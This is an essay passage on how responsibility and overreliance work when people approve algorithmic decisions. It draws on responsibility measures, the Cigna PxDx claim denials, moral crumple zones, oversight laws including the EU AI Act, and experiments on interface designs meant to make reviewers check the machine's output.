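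| Experiment | Student | System | Ideal share | Actual share | Self-rated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Weak | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Weak | Strong, far more cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

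In the first experiment, the students' ratings put the four situations in the same order as their actual shares, and across all six rows the correlation is 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their contribution quite accurately. The comparison shows only that they judged differences in their contribution well, because the researchers never asked them for a percentage and had to put the ratings and shares on a common scale first. The correlation also uses only six group averages, which could hide large individual mistakes.

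In both experiments, weak students relied too much on their own judgment when they used a strong system with the same priorities. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, but in the second experiment these students rated that system's ability to tell good items from defective ones at 5.9 out of 7, and their own at 4.1. They seem to have known that the system was better without realising how little weight their own impression deserved. The instructions may also have encouraged them to test the system, since the researchers had told them that their mission was to rate and compare the two systems.

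The cautious system in the second experiment almost never let a defective item through, but it also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. Only about half the items it marked red were defective, so the students had to judge those for themselves. When it showed green, the item was good 99 per cent of the time, yet the students overruled it far more readily than they should have. If an office set its software to avoid paying any invalid claim, its clerk would be in a similar position. She would have a good deal of real influence over the many claims the software flagged, and should accept its decision on nearly all the others.

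Students were also asked how far they agreed that another person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, weak students' agreement averaged 4.3 for the strong system, although they rated their own contribution with it at only 2.5. In the second, the figures for the strong system with the same priorities were 4.0 and 2.3. The students may have thought that somebody who contributes little to a decision can still be responsible for it. But the two questions were worded differently and were about different people, so the gap is only weak evidence of this. Douer and Meyer did not interpret the gap this way. They compared the pattern of ratings across systems and found it was similar for other people and for the students themselves.

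### A small share and the question of blame

If the software is much better than the clerk and she confirms nearly everything, her share of the responsibility really is small. When she says that the rulings don't feel like hers, she may be describing her influence correctly rather than making an excuse. Douer and Meyer warn that holding such people responsible for bad outcomes can expose them to unjustified liability and to self-blame for results they hardly affected.

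However, a small average share doesn't mean that she was powerless in a particular case. Douer and Meyer discuss another measure of causal responsibility, which applies to a single event after it has happened:

1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, that would have made this person's action decisive. Suppose a committee of 11 refuses a claim by eight votes to three. If two of the eight had voted the other way, the result would have been six to five, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. N is therefore 2, and each of the eight has a responsibility of one third.

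For the clerk who has to approve every ruling, N is 0, because a wrongful refusal would not have gone out if she had overridden it. Her responsibility for it is therefore 1 on this measure, even if she confirms everything and her share on Douer and Meyer's measure is zero. Douer and Meyer prefer an average over future cases because they want to help people design systems, and the other measure needs a known set of actions and a known outcome. Their measure shows whether her rulings differ from the machine's in a way that the machine doesn't determine, while the other shows whether she could have stopped this particular refusal.

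People's feelings of responsibility seem closer to the average share. In the flight simulator, no manoeuvre took effect at the first three levels until the participant pressed the button, yet people felt they had caused it less when the machine had chosen the heading. People who decided in pairs in Kirchkamp and Strobel's study also felt less responsible, although either member could have prevented the selfish split. They may have correctly sensed that they contributed less but overlooked that they could have said no.

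Neither measure accounts for duty. Three hypothetical clerks each confirm all 80 recommendations, including one wrongful refusal. Anna read every file closely and found the refusal convincing. Beth had plenty of time but stopped reading files in March. Carla had six minutes for a two-hundred-page file. All three have an average share of zero and all three pressed the decisive button, but most people would blame Beth more than the others because she could have done her job properly and chose not to.

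Beth's decision to stop reading also comes before the rulings the model covers. That decision is why her share in April is zero, so the zero can hardly excuse it. Her excuse would be even weaker if she stopped because she wanted someone or something else to take the blame. If her managers told her to stop, much of the responsibility for the decision might be theirs.

Foresight matters too, and the formulas leave out what a person knew. If Beth believed on good evidence that the software was never wrong, the refusal would have surprised her. If she knew that it erred on 5 per cent of files, she could expect about four wrong rulings among her 80, though she couldn't tell which. Carla may have known the same figure, but without more time she could do little about it except warn her office.

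How a clerk feels about her role may also change what she does in it. Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that people with a weaker sense of agency are less motivated and less willing to make an effort. If Carla's office gave her more time but she still felt that her checks made no difference, she might go on confirming everything. Her share would then stay at zero, even though she could now have caught some of the errors.

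## Who is responsible when an overloaded person approves a machine's decision

Carla, the clerk with six minutes for a two-hundred-page file, confirmed a refusal that turned out to be wrong. One view is that she is responsible for the error, because the office employs her to check recommendations and she approved one she hadn't checked. Another is that her managers made the decision themselves when they gave her six minutes, since nobody can read two hundred pages in that time.

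Both sides can agree that a person deserves blame for a bad outcome only if she knew or should have known it might happen, had some control over it, and had a fair chance to do something else. They disagree about what an overloaded reviewer could still have done, and how much that matters.

### The reviewer's duty to check

The office could issue the software's rulings unchecked without paying Carla. It pays her to check them, so when she approves a file without reading it, she hasn't done her job. The claimant loses something even if the refusal is correct, because the letter has her name on it and he believes a person considered his case.

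American aviation law treats pilots similarly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes a federal regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of an aircraft and "the final authority" over it. Courts have consistently upheld this responsibility, even though computers now control most of a flight. Elish objects that pilots still carry the responsibility when they share the control. But the rule at least makes clear before take-off who will be held responsible.

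Without such a rule, there may be what Adensamer and colleagues call a "responsibility vacuum". Managers choose the software, developers build it, other staff maintain its data, and the clerk confirms its decisions. It is often unclear who is responsible for a particular decision, which can be frustrating or even dangerous for the person affected.

On this view, Carla meets the conditions of knowledge and control. She knew she hadn't read the file, and the refusal could not go out until she confirmed it. It is less clear whether she had a fair chance to do otherwise, because she couldn't have read the file in the time allowed. But she could have marked it unread, told her supervisor, or spent an hour on it and left nine other files for the next day. Her fault would then be signing as though she had checked, not missing the mistake. But if her supervisor ignores warnings and fires clerks who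 fall behind, even these options may not have given her a fair chance.

### The organisation's part

Elish calls a person in Carla's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

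One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Facing many alarms at once, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. The operators controlled the pumps but didn't know what shutting them off would do.

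In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot raised the nose, which caused a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. The pilots had the authority and enough height to recover, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, and the alarms misled them.

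Elish's third case fits less well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking. Within about ten days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, so the job may have been unreasonable. But police said that the driver had been streaming a television programme. If so, she resembles Beth, the clerk who stopped reading her files even though she had time.

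These cases show that operators can be blamed for failures that other people helped to cause, but not how often this happens, because Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the fault except patients' reports of pain, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly soon after highly publicised accidents. A wrongful refusal of benefits rarely makes the news, so Carla has more to fear from her supervisor or a tribunal than from journalists.

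Elish describes how the public assigns blame, while Adensamer and colleagues address who should bear it: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." They argue that employees can't take responsibility for a system's results unless they have the knowledge to question them and the authority to act against them. When an office introduces such a system, a clerk's job may change from judging files to controlling complicated software, but her training doesn't automatically change with it.

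The same principle applies to time. If each of Carla's 80 files were two hundred pages long, she would have to read 33 pages a minute for eight hours. Managers who knew this would know that most rulings were going out unchecked, and if they kept the quota, they would in effect be choosing to let the software decide. Their responsibility would be smaller if most files were short and Carla could save time on them for the long one, so an average of six minutes per file doesn't by itself show that the workload was impossible.

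### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. The software flags claims that don't match the list, and doctors employed by Cigna sign the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

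At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent six minutes on each, as the clerk does, they would have needed 30,000 hours, or about 90 people working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would be about six years' work at six minutes each.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its PxDx system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a later statement in which Cigna added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

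If the former employees' accounts are right, the system never showed the doctors patient records, so they were not simply too busy to open the files. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped to create the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Managers had therefore designed the approval to take almost no time, and Cigna had delegated the decisions to the list, although doctors nominally approved the denials. This makes the argument for holding the organisation responsible stronger here than in Carla's case.

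The company's leaders also meet the other conditions for blame. A former official who helped come up with the program said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, though Cigna's lawyers approved it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Officials estimated this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The company added the test, although officials acknowledged that patients would be unhappy and might pay more themselves.

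The doctors, however, knew that they hadn't opened the files. Regulators said they expect medical directors to examine patient records and use their expertise, and two former Cigna doctors thought the system unfair. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the doctors who signed the denials could hardly plead ignorance. The reporting doesn't cover what happened to a doctor who refused to sign or asked to see the records, so it is hard to say whether they had a fair chance to do otherwise. They seem to deserve some blame for signing reviews they hadn't carried out, but less for the policy of denying claims in bulk.

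The figures don't show how many denials were wrong. Muney said the system targeted unnecessary or even harmful care, and Cigna might have denied many of the same claims after a full review. ProPublica describes one clear mistake, in which Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that an outside reviewer later found medically necessary. Appeals would reveal few of the other mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials had been wrong and 5 per cent of those patients had appealed, Cigna would have received appeals against only 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials.

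Patients sued two Cigna companies rather than the doctors who had signed the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case. A Cigna medical officer declared that patients always receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial, and that three of the six plaintiffs had received none. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so the court ruled that they couldn't sue over the use of the algorithm. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits but let them amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

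The judge let the plaintiffs proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to the people it insured. According to Mondaq, the insurance plans said that a "medical director" would determine whether care was necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's argument that its discretion allowed it to use an algorithm. As Courthouse News points out, a judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim. The judge has to assume that what they allege is true, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna had abused its discretion, although Mondaq describes it as a finding that it had. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had therefore not yet decided whether a medical director who signs a batch of denials has made the determination the plans require.

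### How often a careful reviewer agrees

Some regulators, in effect, judge a reviewer's diligence by how often she approves what the machine proposes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that European data protection regulators and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warn that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated.

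But a high approval rate may reflect good recommendations. A perfect reviewer would override the clerk's software less than once a day if it is right 99 per cent of the time, and 16 times a day if it is right 80 per cent of the time. A clerk who approves 95 per cent of its recommendations would be too suspicious in the first case and too trusting in the second.

The same problem arises when a programmer uses a coding agent that asks permission before it runs a command. Suppose she approves 97 of 100 requests. If most were to read a file or run a test, she may have had no reason to refuse. Her employer would learn more from whether she treated the few requests that could delete data or send it elsewhere any differently from the rest. Counting the approved changes that later had to be reversed would also help, but only if people would notice most of the bad ones.

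Review time is more informative when it is very short. A doctor can't assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the Cigna figures are good evidence that nobody reviewed the claims individually, though not that the denials were wrong.

### Laws that require a human reviewer

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines. Others require that a person be free to go against the machine's advice, or that the oversight be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask, because they often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones.

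Overseeing an algorithm may be harder than doing the original job. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Oversight can sometimes work, though. Green mentions a study in which child welfare workers overrode many errors made by faulty software, and the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people catch more errors when checking takes little effort. The evidence seems too mixed to conclude that reviewers are always useless, but it is a good reason not to assume that they are effective.

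Green's second objection is that when policymakers treat the reviewer as a safeguard, the public may accept a poor algorithm, and the people who chose it can blame the reviewer when it fails. Detroit police, for example, arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said the failure lay in "a horrible investigation" rather than in the software, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the software.

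Courts can also rely too much on the reviewer. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they use their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green points out that the estimate is useless if it can't change a sentence, and that a judge's discretion is a poor safeguard if it can.

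Green would require the agency to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it for important decisions. Carla's managers would have to show that clerks with six minutes per file catch the software's mistakes. If they couldn't, they would have to change the workload or the software, or do without the software. For decisions that follow fixed rules and need little discretion, Green would accept a trustworthy algorithm that mostly works alone, which seems more honest than employing a clerk to confirm its calculations.

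Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Makers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

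These duties fall on the maker and the employer rather than on Carla. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision. An office could warn its clerks about automation bias, give them an override button and still allow only six minutes for each file. Warnings alone are unlikely to be enough. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. A court might reasonably decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without time to read, but the Act leaves that to interpretation.

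The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems like Carla's, which public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

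### If nobody blames the reviewer

If the office takes the blame for every wrong ruling, its clerks have less reason to look for mistakes. In the checking rule's starting example, the clerk benefits from checking only if she bears at least five-sixths of the loss from a wrong ruling. If she bears none of it, even a ten-second check gains her nothing, unless she cares about the claimant or takes pride in her work. Adensamer and colleagues want to limit employees' responsibility, but they cite evidence that people examine decisions more thoroughly when they feel accountable for them.

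Beth would gain the most from such a policy, because she could say the office was responsible for the system. Doctors at an insurer would also have less reason to object to a system like PxDx if they knew that only the company would answer for a denial.

If managers can blame Carla for every wrongful refusal, they have less reason to hire another clerk or complain to the software company. Blame can improve checking only when the reviewer is able to check. It may persuade Carla to read for the full six minutes, but it doesn't give her more time, and the file still has two hundred pages.

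Managers and reviewers can both be to blame. The Detroit officers could deserve blame for arresting a man based on one match, and their chief for giving them a system he knew was usually wrong. Carla's causal share of a ruling is close to zero, but she may still have had a duty to report that she couldn't do her job. Her managers had a separate duty to give her a manageable workload. If she warned them and they kept the quota, most of the blame should move to them. If she never told them and they had no other way of knowing, more of it stays with her, though managers who set a quota of 80 files should find out how long the files are.

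Adensamer and colleagues built a prototype tool, VERA, to help organisations assign such duties before they introduce a system. Users enter who performs each task, who must answer for each kind of problem, and who has the authority to make changes. The tool then flags tasks assigned to nobody and people who are responsible for something they can't change. The researchers discussed it with experts and industry representatives but postponed their case studies because of the pandemic, so it is unclear how well it works in practice. It also covers authority rather than workload, so it might flag no problem with Carla's position, since she has full authority to override the software.

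An office could record which files went unchecked by adding a third button, marked "not reviewed", to the reviewer's screen. If she pressed it, her managers couldn't later claim that someone had checked the file, and they would have to decide whether to send out the ruling anyway. If she could use the button without being punished and still pressed "confirm" on a file she hadn't read, she would have little excuse.

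## What makes people check the machine and own the decision

A "not reviewed" button would show which files nobody had checked, but it would not make clerks check them. To get the files checked, an office could give clerks more to lose from a mistake, make each check quicker, or show them fewer recommendations. It could also limit the rulings they can choose from, or ask for their own ruling before showing them the software's.

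Any of these remedies might change accuracy, overreliance or felt responsibility, but a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. If the software was usually right, a clerk who overrode every recommendation would never overrely on it, but she would make more mistakes. She could become more accurate by following it more often, without checking anything or feeling more responsible.

### Giving people a stake in the result

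Under the checking rule, a clerk has more reason to look for a wrong ruling if he bears more of the loss from it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes how people behave without that incentive. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid might be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

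The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They still responded correctly more often overall than students without the aid (about 89 times out of 100, compared with 84), because the aid was usually right.

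Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer of both kinds of mistake when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect probably depends a good deal on what people have to answer for. Cigna's monthly scorecards, for example, made its doctors answer for their speed, which gave them a reason to check less.

When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots already answer for their flights, so a researcher's demand may have added little. But in the group's experiments with students and pilots, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more, according to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka et al., 1996). Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful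 people may be more inclined to feel accountable. In the second case, an office couldn't make clerks check more by telling them they are now accountable.

Later tests are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 13 people. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. Accountability made people share more with the agent, which is different from catching its errors.

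Money can also provide a stake. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode about twice as much faulty advice when they received pay and feedback.

Accountability may also lead people to try to please whoever is judging them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often try harder and make better decisions, but can make worse ones when they anticipate someone else's preferences. Almog's participants did this when they turned down good suggestions because he was going to review how often they used the AI. A supervisor who wants accurate rulings should therefore check a sample of files for mistakes, including some on which the clerk agreed with the software, instead of counting her overrides.

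### Telling people to check

Instructions are easier to provide than incentives, and Skitka tested several in a second experiment with the same flight tasks. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned about the two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The experiment also compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs.

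Only the training about mistakes clearly helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had to verify and 3.84 for those with the ordinary training, who could verify but didn't have to. That is a reduction of about a third from the ordinary training, but the students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. People also missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and nothing reduced that number.

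Perhaps the most surprising result is that adding a second person didn't help, since two people should notice more than one. Skitka had considered this possibility beforehand, because people often make less effort in a group than alone. The second person also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. An office that gave every file to two clerks with full workloads might likewise pay for a second check without catching more errors.

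The word "Verify" may have failed because it appeared every time. Students could not use it to work out which instructions were wrong, and they soon had no more reason to react to it than to any other fixed part of the screen. A prompt that appeared only on doubtful recommendations would be more informative, if the software could identify them.

### Making the answer easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance in their largest mazes by highlighting the AI's route. But Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that showing people more of a machine's reasoning can make its mistakes harder for them to find.

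In one study, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with verdicts from an AI that was right on 75 per cent of them. Half of the participants also saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. A disagreement between these two was meant to warn people to look more closely. Half of the people in each group also received written explanations.

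| Verdicts from photographs and specifications | What participants did | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the separate verdicts agreed, people followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the verdicts disagreed, people behaved as though they had not seen them. Agreement was no sign that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen listings on which it was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so one was not independent confirmation of the other.

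Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by about two percentage points overall, which could be chance. It also increased overreliance, with people rejecting 35.8 per cent of the wrong advice compared with 41.9 per cent otherwise. Accuracy could rise along with overreliance because the AI was better at the task than the participants. Always following it would have given the right answer 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups did. On the listings where the verdicts agreed, showing them separately would have made people less accurate if they had responded in the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

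The written explanations did a little better, raising the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. But they did not clearly change how much wrong advice people rejected, and they did not help people tell good advice from bad.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their display described how the AI reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. By contrast, people could check the maze route against the walls. If the clerk's software reported that the payslips and bank statements both supported a refusal, she would still have to read them to find an error. She would save more time if it took her to the line on the payslip that put the claimant over the income limit.

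Disagreement carried no information about accuracy in this experiment, and participants never learned which verdicts were wrong, so they lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment therefore does not show that people would ignore disagreement if it were useful. If an AI made more errors when its sources conflicted, people might learn to look closer, particularly if somebody told them what the conflict meant.

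### Giving advice less often

Every recommendation gives a person something else to judge. In a study of hospital radiologists, doctors in two of three departments stopped using the AI's findings because they found it too demanding to weigh them against their own. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* and test a possible remedy, an AI that sometimes gives no advice.

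Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good answers and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds. The AI gave some participants, picked at random, no advice on two of the first six questions, and gave the others advice on all six. On the last two questions, it always recommended an answer different from the participant's own, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

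The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched 53.3 per cent of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, and 38.2 per cent if it had not. The other participants switched slightly less often after the AI had withheld advice (68.1 per cent compared with 73.4), though that difference could be due to chance. The contrast between the two groups was statistically significant.

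When confident participants gave a poor first answer, they initially followed the AI about 60 per cent of the time in both conditions. Later they followed it 67.2 per cent of the time if it had withheld advice and 41.4 per cent if it had advised on everything, so withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline. These figures are based on just 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental burden. On a five-point scale, confident participants rated the burden at 2.14 when the AI sometimes withheld advice and 2.64 when it did not. The others rated it at 2.81 either way. But in their own analysis, the researchers traced only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance to lower burden, compared with a total difference of about 15 points. Participants rated the burden at the end, so some may have found the task easier because they had gone along with the AI.

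The advice that one group did not receive was also the least useful kind. In the same cases, the AI recommended a different good answer to the other group, even if the answer they had already chosen was just as good. Confident people might reasonably lose patience with an adviser that corrects good answers. The researchers found that people who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but they could test this on only a small group of confident participants.

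An exploratory analysis suggests that withholding advice improved confident people's final answers relative to other people's. The analysis can't show whether withholding advice affects overreliance, because every recommendation was good. If some recommendations had been wrong, confident people who had become more receptive might have accepted more of the wrong ones too.

Participants had just as many decisions to make, because they still had to answer the questions on which the AI gave no advice. The clerk would have to do the same. If the software withheld its recommendation on the 16 files where it was least certain, she would have to decide the hardest fifth of her work without help, and six minutes a file might no longer be enough. But she would have more influence. If she confirmed all the remaining recommendations and granted half the claims in each group of files, her share of causal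 responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure would rise from zero to 20 per cent.

### Narrowing the choice

A machine could also reduce the work by ruling out bad options and letting the person choose among the rest. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as a low battery or an obstacle. Participants had seven seconds to pick from six actions, such as flying higher or landing. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The action that would save the drone was always available in the first nine videos.

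People with only one available action saved the drone more often and decided faster than everyone else. They also found the task less taxing than people with four or six actions did. But they felt less autonomous. On a seven-point scale, they rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points lower than the other groups did after the first video, and 0.6 to 0.9 points lower after the ninth. They also came to see the work as less meaningful after about ten minutes.

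The gain in accuracy depended on the AI never greying out the right action. If it had, nobody could have chosen that action and saved the drone. Under the checking rule, checking has no benefit for a person with only one option, because they can't correct an error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people rely too much on the AI, although this design would force them to follow it whenever it was wrong.

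Two options were enough to restore most of the feeling of autonomy, and four or six did not clearly add to it. This could help designers who want to rule out dangerous actions without demoralising staff, but Faas and colleagues warn that an employer could offer meaningless choices to make people feel in control. For example, a clerk who could only refuse a claim, or refuse it and send a leaflet, would have no influence over the outcome.

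Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also saved the drone more often. Autonomy may have improved their decisions, or saving the drone may have made them feel more autonomous, since participants learned after every video whether it had survived.

Workers who lose the power to decide sometimes work around the system. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose job had become entering applicants' details and passing on an AI's decision. Some began altering the details to influence the result. They had taken back part of the decision, but anyone who later read the records would have thought the machine had based it on accurate information.

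### Asking for an answer first

If fluent advice displaces thinking, people should think before they see it. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues proposed cognitive forcing, a set of designs that keep people from going straight to the machine's answer. A person might have to give her own answer before she sees the AI's, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. Answering first also shows her when she disagrees with the machine, which she might never notice if she started from its recommendation.

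Welzel and Vincent (2026) report in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* that these designs reduced overreliance but made the system less pleasant and harder to use. Mishra and colleagues likewise say the designs take more effort. Welzel and Vincent also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people preferred more automated AI help because it was easier, although it had less cognitive benefit. If an office let clerks switch such a design off, most of them probably would.

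Newer experiments suggest that answering first is not enough by itself. Johnson's participants diagnosed each X-ray alone first, yet when they were right and the AI was then wrong, the median participant kept the right answer less than half the time. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, less confident participants who received advice every time also answered first, but still gave up their answer on almost three-quarters of the final questions. This did no harm because the advice was good. Everyone in both experiments answered first, so neither shows how much worse people would have done if they had seen the advice straight away.

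Another approach is to give people an unfinished answer. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people write two short pieces about a story by O. Henry. The AI offered a complete answer for the analysis but only key points and a structure for the creative piece. People's writing resembled the AI's more when they had seen a complete answer. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and because the suggestions contained no errors, borrowing from them was not overreliance. The researchers then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text matches the AI's. Four people tried it, and their comments suggest it made them more aware of what they were borrowing.

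All these designs make people think more, even though having too much to think about is supposed to be the cause of the problem. Suppose the clerk needs two extra minutes per file to reach her own ruling before she sees the software's. She could then finish only 60 files in an eight-hour day instead of 80. If her office kept the quota at 80, the quickest way to make up the time would be to type "refuse" as her first answer on every file and then change it to whatever the software recommended. The records would wrongly suggest that she always formed her own view and often changed it after seeing the software's.

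The office could instead ask her to rule first on only 20 of the files, which would take 40 minutes. If it chose them at random and the software was wrong on 5 per cent of files, they would contain one of its four mistakes on average. They would contain more if the office chose the files on which the software was least confident, and its confidence was a good guide to its errors. But with a random sample, the clerk and her managers could compare her rulings with the software's and gradually learn how often it was wrong, which she can't learn from the few claimants who appeal.

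Either way, the office would have to give her the 40 minutes. Cognitive forcing can stop people from skipping the thinking only if they have time for it, so it is most likely to help people like Beth, who had time to read her files and didn't. Carla, with six minutes for two hundred pages, would gain little from having to guess before she saw the recommendation.

### Feeling responsible for the result

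The experiments contain very little about how responsible people felt. Skitka came closest to linking this feeling with overreliance. After the first flight experiment, she asked students who had used the automated aid how strongly they agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for watching the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had missed more unannounced events and followed more wrong instructions.

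This fits the view that people who hand over responsibility stop checking. But the students answered at the end, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done. They may also have taken "responsibility" to mean the job of watching the gauges, not blame for missing something.

Faas and colleagues planned to measure responsibility more directly. They made a crash unavoidable in the tenth video so that every participant would have a failure to feel responsible for, then asked about responsibility in the last questionnaire. Their analysis covers autonomy and motivation but not those answers. It would be useful to know whether people with one available action blamed themselves less than people with six, since none of them could have prevented the crash.

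Clerks can feel autonomous without feeling responsible, and can feel either without influencing the outcome. To test whether it helps to rule before seeing the machine's recommendation, an office could randomly assign some clerks to rule before seeing it and others to rule afterwards. Both groups would get the same files, including some with wrong recommendations, and enough time to read them. Researchers would count the mistakes each group caught and ask the clerks how responsible they felt for the ones they missed. If ruling first made clerks feel more responsible but didn't help them catch more mistakes, they would feel worse about wrongful refusals without preventing any more of them.
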